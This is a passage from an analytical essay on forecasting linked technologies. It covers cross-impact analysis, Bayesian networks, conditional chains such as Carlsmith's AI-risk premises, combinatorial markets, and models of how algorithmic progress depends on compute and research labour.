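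AuditForecast, the system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, comes closer to a fair comparison between a formula and a language model's own judgement. It starts from a model-based prior, looks for evidence that the prior does not already include, merges or drops overlapping factors, and has a language model assign a likelihood ratio to each remaining factor. On 37 Polymarket events, multiplying the odds by these ratios gave a Brier score of 0.076. Letting the language model combine the evidence in prose gave 0.082, as did using the formula without the check for overlapping factors. These differences are small for 37 events, but they suggest that a formula can at least match a model's own judgement if the prior is good and the evidence doesn't repeat it.

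The ratios may still need tempering. For AuditForecast's stock price questions, another language model compared GPT-5.4's ratios with what later happened. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and that GPT-5.4 had overstated the evidence considerably more often than it had understated it, though hindsight may have influenced these verdicts. The small models that Yuan and colleagues tested, by contrast, changed their forecasts too little. A tempering factor that suits one model and one way of asking could therefore make another system's forecasts worse.

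## Joint forecasts for technologies that affect each other

Separate forecasts for two technologies leave out any link between them, just as separate forecasts for Dubcek's reforms and a Soviet invasion did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth in training compute has a 70% chance of continuing for the next few years. An algorithmic milestone has a 60% chance if the growth continues and a 20% chance if it stops. The joint distribution is then:

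| | Milestone | No milestone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 42% | 28% | 70% |
| Compute growth stops | 6% | 24% | 30% |
| Total | 48% | 52% | 100% |

Multiplying the separate forecasts as if the advances were independent gives a 34% chance of both (0.7 × 0.48) instead of 42%, and a 16% chance of neither (0.3 × 0.52) instead of 24%. This overstates how much good and bad surprises will offset each other.

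Now suppose a report arrives with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of continued compute growth. The odds go from 7:3 to 7:1, or 87.5%. If the report bears on the milestone only through compute, the milestone's new probability is

0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 55%

The forecast has risen from 48% without any direct evidence about algorithms. The link also works in the other direction, so a report with a ratio of 3 in favour of the milestone would raise the forecast for compute growth from 70% to 79%.

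The milestone's rise to 55% came from the compute report, so treating it as a further reason to expect compute growth would count that report twice. To avoid this, the forecaster can multiply each cell of the table by the probability of the news given that cell's outcome, then rescale the cells to add up to 100%. If independent reports with a ratio of 3 arrive for both technologies, this method gives a 75% chance that both advances happen. Updating each forecast only on its own report and multiplying the results gives 64%.

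The table grows quickly as the forecaster adds events. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations of outcomes. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, count almost ten million for ten factors with five possible outcomes each. Nobody can judge that many probabilities directly, so forecasters need ways to build a joint distribution from fewer judgements.

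### Common causes, direct effects and feedback

The same table can result from different causes. More compute may let researchers test more ideas, which would directly affect the milestone. Or an investment boom may pay for both chips and researchers. Suppose a boom has a 50% chance, compute growth has a 98% chance of continuing in a boom and 42% otherwise, and the milestone has a 78% chance in a boom and 18% otherwise. If neither advance affects the other, these numbers give exactly the four percentages in the table. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) gives the example of a heat alarm and a smoke alarm, which tend to go off together although neither triggers the other.

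A forecaster who learns only that compute growth has stopped should lower the milestone's probability to 20% in either case. Suppose instead that a government stops the growth with a cap on chips, for reasons unrelated to investment. The forecast should still fall to 20% if compute directly affects the milestone, but it should stay at 48% if the boom is the common cause. The forecaster therefore also needs to know why growth stopped.

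Technologies can also affect each other in turn. Reaching the milestone might attract money for more chips, which would help researchers reach the next milestone. A single "compute growth" variable can't represent this feedback, because it would have to come both before and after the milestone. The forecaster needs separate variables for growth this year and next year.

Suppose next year's growth has an 80% chance if researchers reach the milestone this year and a 50% chance if they don't. If the milestone has a 48% chance, the overall chance of growth next year is 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.52 × 0.5, or 64%. If a chip cap stops this year's growth and compute directly affects the milestone, the chance of reaching the milestone falls to 20% and the chance of growth next year falls to 56%, even if the government lifts the cap at the end of this year.

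### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966, originally for a card game called Future that Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how much to raise or lower the probabilities of other events.

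*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes the later computer version. Experts choose a set of events, usually between 10 and 40, and give each an initial probability. For every pair, they estimate how probable one event would become if the other occurred. The program converts the answers to odds. In one of Gordon's tables, an event's probability rises from 25% to 60% if another occurs, so its odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, a factor of 4.5.

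The program picks an event at random and uses a random number to decide whether it occurs. It then multiplies the odds of the other events by the matching factors, which differ depending on whether the event occurred. It continues until it has decided every event, then repeats the process many times. The share of runs in which an event occurs is its new probability. To test a policy, the analyst changes a probability and runs the program again. In an example about the chemical industry, setting the probability of government intervention in innovation to 100% raised the probability of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 29%.

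The experts' answers have to be consistent. For two events with probabilities P(A) and P(B), Gordon gives these limits:

[P(A) + P(B) − 1] / P(B) ≤ P(A | B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

If compute growth has a probability of 70% and the milestone has a probability of 48%, the milestone's probability given compute growth must lie between 26% and 69%. An expert who said 90% would be implying a 63% probability that both happen, which is more than the milestone's total probability of 48%.

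Answers can pass this test and still contradict each other, as they do in Gordon's chemical industry table. A sixfold expansion in the use of plastics has a 15% chance, and greater government intervention has a 20% chance. The expansion raises the chance of intervention to 30%, but intervention lowers the chance of the expansion to 10%. The first answer implies that both happen with probability 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, and the second implies 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. With only these two events, the program would use each order half the time and give a joint probability of 3.25%, close to the 3% for unrelated events. The two substantial effects the experts described would nearly cancel out in the results.

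Both answers may be sensible as claims about causes, because more plastic could provoke regulation, which could then hold back plastic. The experts could express this feedback consistently by putting dates on the events.

The program also wrongly multiplies the factors from different events as if they were independent evidence. Suppose two events nearly always occur together, and each raises the odds of a third by a factor of 4. If the third starts at 50%, it should rise to about 80% when both occur, but the program raises it to 94%. Gordon acknowledged that combinations of three or more events may matter, but asking about them would take far more work. Pairs alone require 90 judgements for ten events and 1,560 for forty, and he warned that people were likely to tire before finishing. He also considered it unproven that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional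 ones.

Several repairs replace the simulation with direct calculations on the joint distribution. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) proposed bounds on the chance that several events all happen or all fail to happen. Salo and colleagues treat each expert statement as a constraint on the joint distribution and calculate the highest and lowest risk that the constraints allow. If we know only that compute growth has a 70% chance and the milestone 48%, the chance of both could range from 18% to 48%. If we also know that compute growth doesn't make the milestone less likely, the lower limit rises to 34%.

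They recommend such bounds for cases like nuclear waste storage, where underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. They criticise a popular variant that rates links from −3 to +3 and keeps only the combinations of outcomes that fit the ratings best. In one published example, it kept 3 of 324 combinations, and a risk estimate based on those three could miss most of the danger.

Roponen and Salo instead ask experts how many times more likely one event becomes if another occurs. This multiplier, P(A | B)/P(A), stays the same if A and B are swapped. In the compute example, it is 0.60/0.48 = 1.25 for the milestone and 0.875/0.70 = 1.25 for compute growth. The experts therefore make only half as many judgements, and they can't make the plastics mistake. Their answers can still contradict each other in other ways. In an example about an imaginary island's electricity supply, plausible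 multipliers produce joint probabilities that add up to 101.4%. Roponen and Salo therefore look for the coherent joint distribution closest to the experts' answers, and identify which answers differ most from it.

Different joint distributions can fit the same answers about pairs equally well. In the earlier example of two fair coins that may or may not match, answers about pairs would show no connection, because seeing only one coin gives no information about whether they match.

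### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network needs fewer judgements because it leaves out links that don't matter. It consists of a diagram, with an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects, and a table for each event that gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any full combination of outcomes.

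Suppose the algorithmic milestone would make a commercial product more likely. The product has a 50% chance if researchers reach the milestone and a 10% chance if they don't. With the milestone at 48%, the product's overall probability is 29%. If compute affects the product only through the milestone, five numbers are enough to calculate the probabilities of all eight combinations of the three events. The report that raised the milestone's probability to 55% also raises the product's to 32%. Ten yes-or-no events in a chain like this would need 19 numbers instead of 1,023.

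The saving is smaller when an event has many causes, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities by itself. Arrows also can't form a loop, so modeling feedback again requires a separate variable for each period.

A missing arrow can go unnoticed for a long time if forecasters check only the overall probabilities. Suppose the product also needs many chips to run, so that after the milestone it has a 55% chance if compute growth continues and only 15% if it stops. Averaged over both cases, the chance after the milestone is still 50%, and the product's overall probability is still 29%. But if compute growth stops, the network without the extra arrow gives the product an 18% chance, when the correct figure is 11%.

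### Chains of conditional probabilities

Some forecasts follow a single path through such a network. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks an argument for catastrophe into a series of premises and gives each a probability. As summarised in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), the first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with certain advanced abilities. Later premises are that some of the systems' power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

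By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance that they all happen, but only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. One objection, known as the multiple-stage fallacy, is that people rarely make this assumption and instead judge each step as things stand today, which makes the product too low.

Multiplying the probabilities of related steps can produce a large error, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress is fast. Each of five steps has a 90% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow, and in either case the steps are independent of each other. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the five gives 8%. The correct chance that all five happen is about 30%, because each step that happens is evidence of fast progress and so makes the next more likely.

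| Step | Probability from today's point of view | Probability if all earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 60% | 89% | 30% |

The right probability is 30%, almost four times the naive estimate. Once the first step has happened, the chance of all five should be 49%, but someone who kept every remaining step at 60% would estimate 13%.

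Groups can make a similar mistake even if each member reasons correctly. Suppose half of a panel is sure that progress will be fast and gives each of five steps a 90% chance, while the other half is sure that it will be slow and gives each step 30%. Multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the results gives 30%, but averaging the panel's answers to each step and then multiplying gives 8%. A survey of this kind should calculate each person's final probability before averaging.

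The number of steps can also affect the result. If a claim that deserves a probability of 80% is split into four equally likely steps, each step needs almost 95%. People who hesitate to go above 90%, and so give each step 90%, would end at 66%, and more steps would lower the result further. A single chain also covers only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges that there are many other ways to worry about existential catastrophe from AI, so the product of his premises' probabilities is not an estimate of the total risk.

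Multiplication is not itself a fallacy. Defenders of multi-step estimates can reply that people make the opposite error when they judge a vivid story as a whole, because they overlook how many things have to go right. Splitting the story into steps also shows which step two people disagree about. I don't expect either approach to be reliable by itself, so a forecaster should also estimate the final outcome directly and try to explain any large gap between the two estimates.

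### Conditional questions

A chain follows only the branch in which every step happens. With conditional questions, a forecaster covers both branches by estimating the probability of an outcome if an earlier event happens and if it doesn't. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each branch, must equal the forecaster's overall probability of the outcome, which gives a quick check for contradictions.

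McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used such questions in *Conditional Trees* to find early signs of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction.

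McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by the value of information, which depends on both the size of a possible update and its probability. The squared changes from the movement test can illustrate this, though the measure used in the ranking may differ in detail. In the compute example, learning whether growth continues moves the milestone's probability from 48% to either 60% or 20%. The expected squared change is 0.034, or 13% of the movement budget of 0.25. An event that would raise the probability to 98% but has a 1% chance of happening accounts for only 1% of the budget.

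Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But the best question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, had only 6.3% of the maximum possible value, and the best platform question had 0.3%. The exact ratio means little because it comes from eight forecasters making quick judgements about very small probabilities. The ratings also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody knows yet whether they will or whether they would be right to.

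Conditional forecasts are slow to test. They can be scored only if their condition is met, so a forecast whose condition has a 10% chance of being met will go unscored nine times in ten. Metaculus's *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the extinction question with four of the study's indicators, and that series runs until 2100.

### Combinatorial markets

A combinatorial prediction market lets many people maintain one joint distribution. Traders can bet on an event or on its probability given another event, and the market adjusts every linked forecast. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) gives an example in which forecasters have linked honeybee losses to cherry production. If they then raise their estimate of honeybee losses, the SciCast market automatically lowers its estimate of cherry production.

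Ordinary markets work badly when few people want to trade on each question. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) presents market scoring rules as the solution. Under these rules, a trader can change the market's current probability without a trading partner, and later wins or loses points depending on whether the change improved it.

For example, suppose a trader raises the probability of the milestone given continued compute growth from 60% to 75%. Under a logarithmic rule scaled to 100 points, the trader gains 100 × ln(0.75/0.60), or about 22 points, if compute growth continues and the milestone is reached. The trader loses about 47 points if compute growth continues but the milestone is not reached, and neither gains nor loses points if compute growth stops. The trade leaves the probability of continued compute growth at 70% and raises the milestone's overall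 probability from 48% to 58.5%.

With 700 yes-or-no questions, the number of possible combinations of answers has 211 digits, so the market has to store the joint distribution as a Bayesian network. *Announcing*, a blog post about SciCast's launch, mentions a method for exact calculation in networks that are nearly tree-shaped, with few alternative paths between questions. Traders may therefore want to add more cross-links than the market can handle with exact calculation.

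IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that funded SciCast, reports that the market had more than 10,000 participants and over 700 questions, and that it was up to 40% more accurate than its benchmarks. "Up to" suggests a best case, and the figure doesn't show how much the links between questions contributed to the improvement. According to Wikipedia's *SciCast*, the market had lost its main IARPA funding and was on hiatus by January 2016.

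Linked outcomes also make it harder to identify good forecasters, since one surprise can settle many questions in the same direction. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain type of competition will probably select a nearly optimal forecaster if it has enough events. The number of events needed for this guarantee grows with the square of the size of the groups of strongly correlated events. Groups five times as large would therefore need 25 times as many events, though fewer may be enough in practice.

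### Correlated trends

A forecaster can use correlated random walks for quantities that grow every year, which yes-or-no events represent poorly. In this model, each technology's yearly growth is its expected growth plus a random error, and the errors of different technologies tend to go in the same direction.

Take effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. On a logarithmic scale, the two growth rates add up, and so do their errors. If each yearly error has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the correlation is r, the standard deviation of the sum is

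√(0.3² + 0.3² + 2 × r × 0.3 × 0.3)

The standard deviation of annual growth in log effective compute is 0.42 if the correlation is 0 and 0.54 if it is 0.6. The difference matters most for extreme outcomes. The chance that effective compute ends the year at least 0.9 natural log units above its expected level, or about 2.5 times that level, rises from 1.7% to 4.7%.

To predict whether one technology will keep pace with another, as safety methods must with AI capabilities, a forecaster needs the difference between the two errors. The correlation between the errors reduces the uncertainty in that difference from 0.42 to 0.27.

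News about one trend also changes the forecast for the other. If the correlation is 0.6 and compute grows 0.3 more than expected, the forecaster should raise the forecast for growth in algorithmic efficiency by 0.18. The standard deviation of that forecast falls from 0.3 to 0.24.

Errors can also persist from year to year. If each year's errors are independent of the previous years', the uncertainty about the sum after four years is twice the one-year figure, or 1.07 at a correlation of 0.6. If the forecaster has the growth rates wrong and the same error recurs every year, the uncertainty is four times the one-year figure, or 2.15.

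A copula extends this approach to forecasts that don't follow normal curves. It is a joint distribution of percentiles, so it specifies how often one quantity is near the top of its range when another is. The forecaster draws two correlated numbers from normal curves, converts each to a percentile, and looks up each percentile in the forecast for the corresponding technology. This preserves the separate forecasts exactly and adds a link between them.

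The normal copula underestimates the chance of joint disasters if extreme events affect everything at once. At a correlation of 0.6, when one technology's result is in its worst 5%, the other has a 31% chance of being in its worst 5% too. For the worst 1%, that chance falls to 19%. A war that destroyed chip factories might well set back both technologies, so the forecaster would do better to add it as a separate scenario.

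The correlation is hard to estimate. If ten years of data show a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. The forecaster would have to rely partly on judgement or on evidence from other technologies.

### Evidence from patents

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, used citations in almost ten million US patents from 1836 to 2017 to measure how much each of about 650 fields of technology relied on the others. They found that patenting grew faster in fields that cited fast-growing fields, and that the relationship was stronger over ten years than over one. When they redirected the citations at random, the correlation fell to about zero, so a general rise in patenting can't explain the pattern.

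Their model also allows feedback. In an example with two technologies that draw equally on each other's knowledge and their own, research effort grows by 2% a year in the first and 5% in the second, and knowledge eventually grows by 2.75% and 4.25% a year. If the first technology's research effort grows by 4% instead, knowledge growth eventually rises to 4.25% and 4.75%, so the second technology benefits even though its own research effort still grows by 5%.

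In a simplified version with yearly steps, each technology's growth equals half the growth of its research effort plus a quarter of the two technologies' combined growth in the previous year. In the first year after the change, the first technology's growth jumps to 3.75% and the second's stays at 4.25%. In the second year, they reach 4% and 4.5%, because the first technology's extra knowledge has begun to help both. The increases then get smaller each year as growth approaches the long-run rates.

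Pichler and colleagues tested the network model by fitting it to data up to 2002 and predicting patenting from 2003 to 2017. They compared it with standard models that forecast each field from its own history. The network model's average error, as a percentage of the true number of patents, was 28 points smaller than the standard models' when it was given the actual future growth of neighbouring fields, and 20 points smaller without that information.

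The second result is the relevant one for forecasters, because they don't know how neighbouring technologies will grow. The network model did better on average in 63% of fields but significantly worse in 18%. All the forecasts started from 2002, so they test the model on only one new period.

Citations don't show that progress in one field caused progress in another. Battery and electric car patents might cite each other heavily while both fields grow because of the same subsidies. Pichler and colleagues also kept the list of fields fixed, which leaves out newly emerging technologies. Counting patents also doesn't measure how much a technology has improved. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) still describes the way a shock in one sector spreads to others as uncertain. The patent data therefore justify expecting linked technologies to grow together, but a forecaster who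 wants to know how much extra compute would speed up progress in algorithms needs evidence about those two technologies.

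## How algorithmic progress depends on compute

If this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's to reach the same performance, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. If physical training compute quadruples in the same year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows by a factor of 12.

Forecasters usually extrapolate the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency separately and multiply them. This works if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and if researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate when compute grows more slowly. There is evidence against both. Correlated random walks don't solve the problem, because they correlate the errors in the two growth rates but still treat the underlying trends as separate.

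### Innovations that pay off only at scale

In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations produced this gain. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, swapping out one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

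Most components changed the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Together, all the changes, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network) to Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so innovations can overlap much as news reports do. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test raises the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

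They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted this formula to the most efficient runs:

prediction error = 1.9 + constant × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the error that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. To match it, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an α of 0.089, which suggests that they save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

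The other innovation that helps at large scale is dividing compute better between larger models and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues used a formula to calculate the gain from this change, assuming that developers followed the old advice and then the new.

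The table gives their reconstruction of progress since 2012 for a large training run of 2023.

| Innovation | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times |
| Everything else | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a training run about a million times smaller, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Someone with a small compute budget would then have gained less from better algorithms than from better hardware, which improves about 32-fold in ten years under Moore's law.

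The 3,360 is an extrapolation to runs with tens of thousands of times as much compute as the experiments used. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total to 485 or 35,860, even if the curves still match the small-scale measurements. The two innovations account for most of the progress in all these versions, so this finding is much more reliable than the total. But the experiments did not cover better data or anything introduced after 2023, including recent reinforcement learning methods.

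### Progress relative to what

If innovations increase efficiency more at larger scales, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Suppose developers train the same kind of modern Transformer every year, using more compute each time but inventing nothing new after the first year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, it is always twice as efficient, so the measured growth rate is zero.

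The 63% comes from compute growth of about 4.1 times a year. If compute only doubled each year, the same calculation would give about 27%. A forecaster who had extrapolated the 63% as a separate trend would then overestimate algorithmic progress because compute growth had slowed.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large training runs. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

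capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too, and doubling T then quadruples capability to 400.

But they also suggest why past experience may exaggerate the dependence. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well with more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

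Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would be ineffective, but as only weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to forecast the future.

### How compute helps researchers find algorithms

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a research production function, which relates the rate of discovery to the resources that go into research. A simple version is

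dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which requires

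growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

These are logarithmic growth rates, so fourfold annual growth counts as ln 4, or 1.39. Under this model, if experimental compute stayed constant, researchers would keep finding improvements, but the rate of algorithmic progress would fall towards zero.

In a hypothetical case, compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x. Compute growth then drops to 2x for both training and experiments. Someone forecasting the two separately would leave efficiency growth at 3x and predict that effective compute grows 6x a year. But under the research production function, halving the growth rate of compute (ln 2 is half of ln 4) also halves the growth rate of efficiency in the long run. Efficiency then grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73x a year, and effective compute grows 2 × 1.73, or about 3.5x.

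The change takes time because researchers can still find improvements at the old level of difficulty. If β is 1, the forecasts are:

| Year after compute slows | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times | 4.9 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 6 times |
| 3 | 1.9 times | 3.8 times | 6 times |
| Long run | 1.7 times | 3.5 times | 6 times |

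After three years, effective compute has grown about 75 times, compared with 216 times under separate forecasts. In the first year, the gap is small enough that a forecaster could easily miss it in noisy data.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this production function to the time horizon, a measure of AI capability from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

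They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that it rises by a fixed percentage for each 1% increase. Call that percentage γ. Then

growth rate of horizon = γ × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithms)

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, substituting the long-run rule for algorithms gives

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

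The forecaster doesn't need to know γ, λ or β separately, because their combined effect is already visible in the past trend:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of compute halves, a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's own spending projections, which the press reported in September 2025. In that scenario, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

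To check that γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in log time horizon, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's size and data were balanced. The slope implies that doubling training compute raises the time horizon by about 37%. But the line flattened somewhat at the high end, and allowing for this lengthened the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

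The model also requires steady growth in both compute and time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put AI systems on a single scale using 38 benchmarks and found that frontier capabilities grew almost twice as fast after the spring of 2024 as before. Unless compute growth nearly doubled as well, something else contributed to the acceleration. The new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a likely cause. The projected delays are therefore more useful for illustrating how much a slowdown could matter than for predicting dates.

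The strongest assumption is that compute is the only input to research. That rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with human researchers as a second input, using estimates for OpenAI, where staff grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then reduced time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because slower growth in training compute directly slows the growth of effective compute, even if research doesn't slow.

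### Whether labour can replace compute

That version assumes a fixed, moderate ability to replace compute with labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this ability using the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds research back.

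Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and AI systems increase the supply of research labour tenfold while compute stays fixed. Effective research effort rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but does not rise if the elasticity is zero, because there is no spare compute for the extra researchers' experiments.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. An alternative estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that they are almost perfect complements.

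The results differ because of how they measure the compute that research needs. In the baseline, researchers use raw compute. It became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms used far more of it per researcher, as they would if compute could replace labour. In the alternative, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models:

number of frontier experiments = constant × research compute / training compute

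Models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Firms still spent a growing share of their research budgets on experiments, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with researchers.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the alternative estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. The one-third figure may also be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The baseline result is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, just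 on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

### Feedback loops and bottlenecks

Better AI systems can do more AI research, so algorithms may feed back into their own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. That requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

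return to research × gain in research effort from capabilities × gain in capabilities from algorithms > 1

The measure of capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. The return to research is about 1, since research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. A one-point gain would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

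Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. The index had risen about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. This implies that productivity grew about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, so they conclude the loop has not been strong enough over this period.

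At 9% per point, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. The loop more than doubles the long-run effect of extra research resources, but it doesn't sustain acceleration without them.

The 9% could understate the current strength of the loop, even if the engineers exaggerated, because it is an average over a period in which AI systems became much more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

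Bottlenecks could weaken it again. AI systems may run short of compute for experiments, good data or human judgement about which ideas to try. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The easy improvements may run out first, in which case a burst of rapid progress would be weak evidence about progress the following year.

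In a slower feedback loop, better AI systems earn more money, which pays for more chips, which help developers build better systems. A chip shortage this year could therefore reduce compute growth for several years, even after the factories recover, because developers would have earned less money to spend on chips.

### Uncertainty about past algorithmic progress

All these forecasts start from an estimate of how fast algorithms have improved, and nobody can observe this directly. Ho and colleagues describe a model's capability as

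capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. They estimated k from three families of Meta's language models, each with members of different sizes that share a training method.

| Family | k | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 95% interval |
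|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

Their central estimate is a factor of 6 per year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons to estimate a factor of 3.5 per year, with an interval from about 2 to 37.

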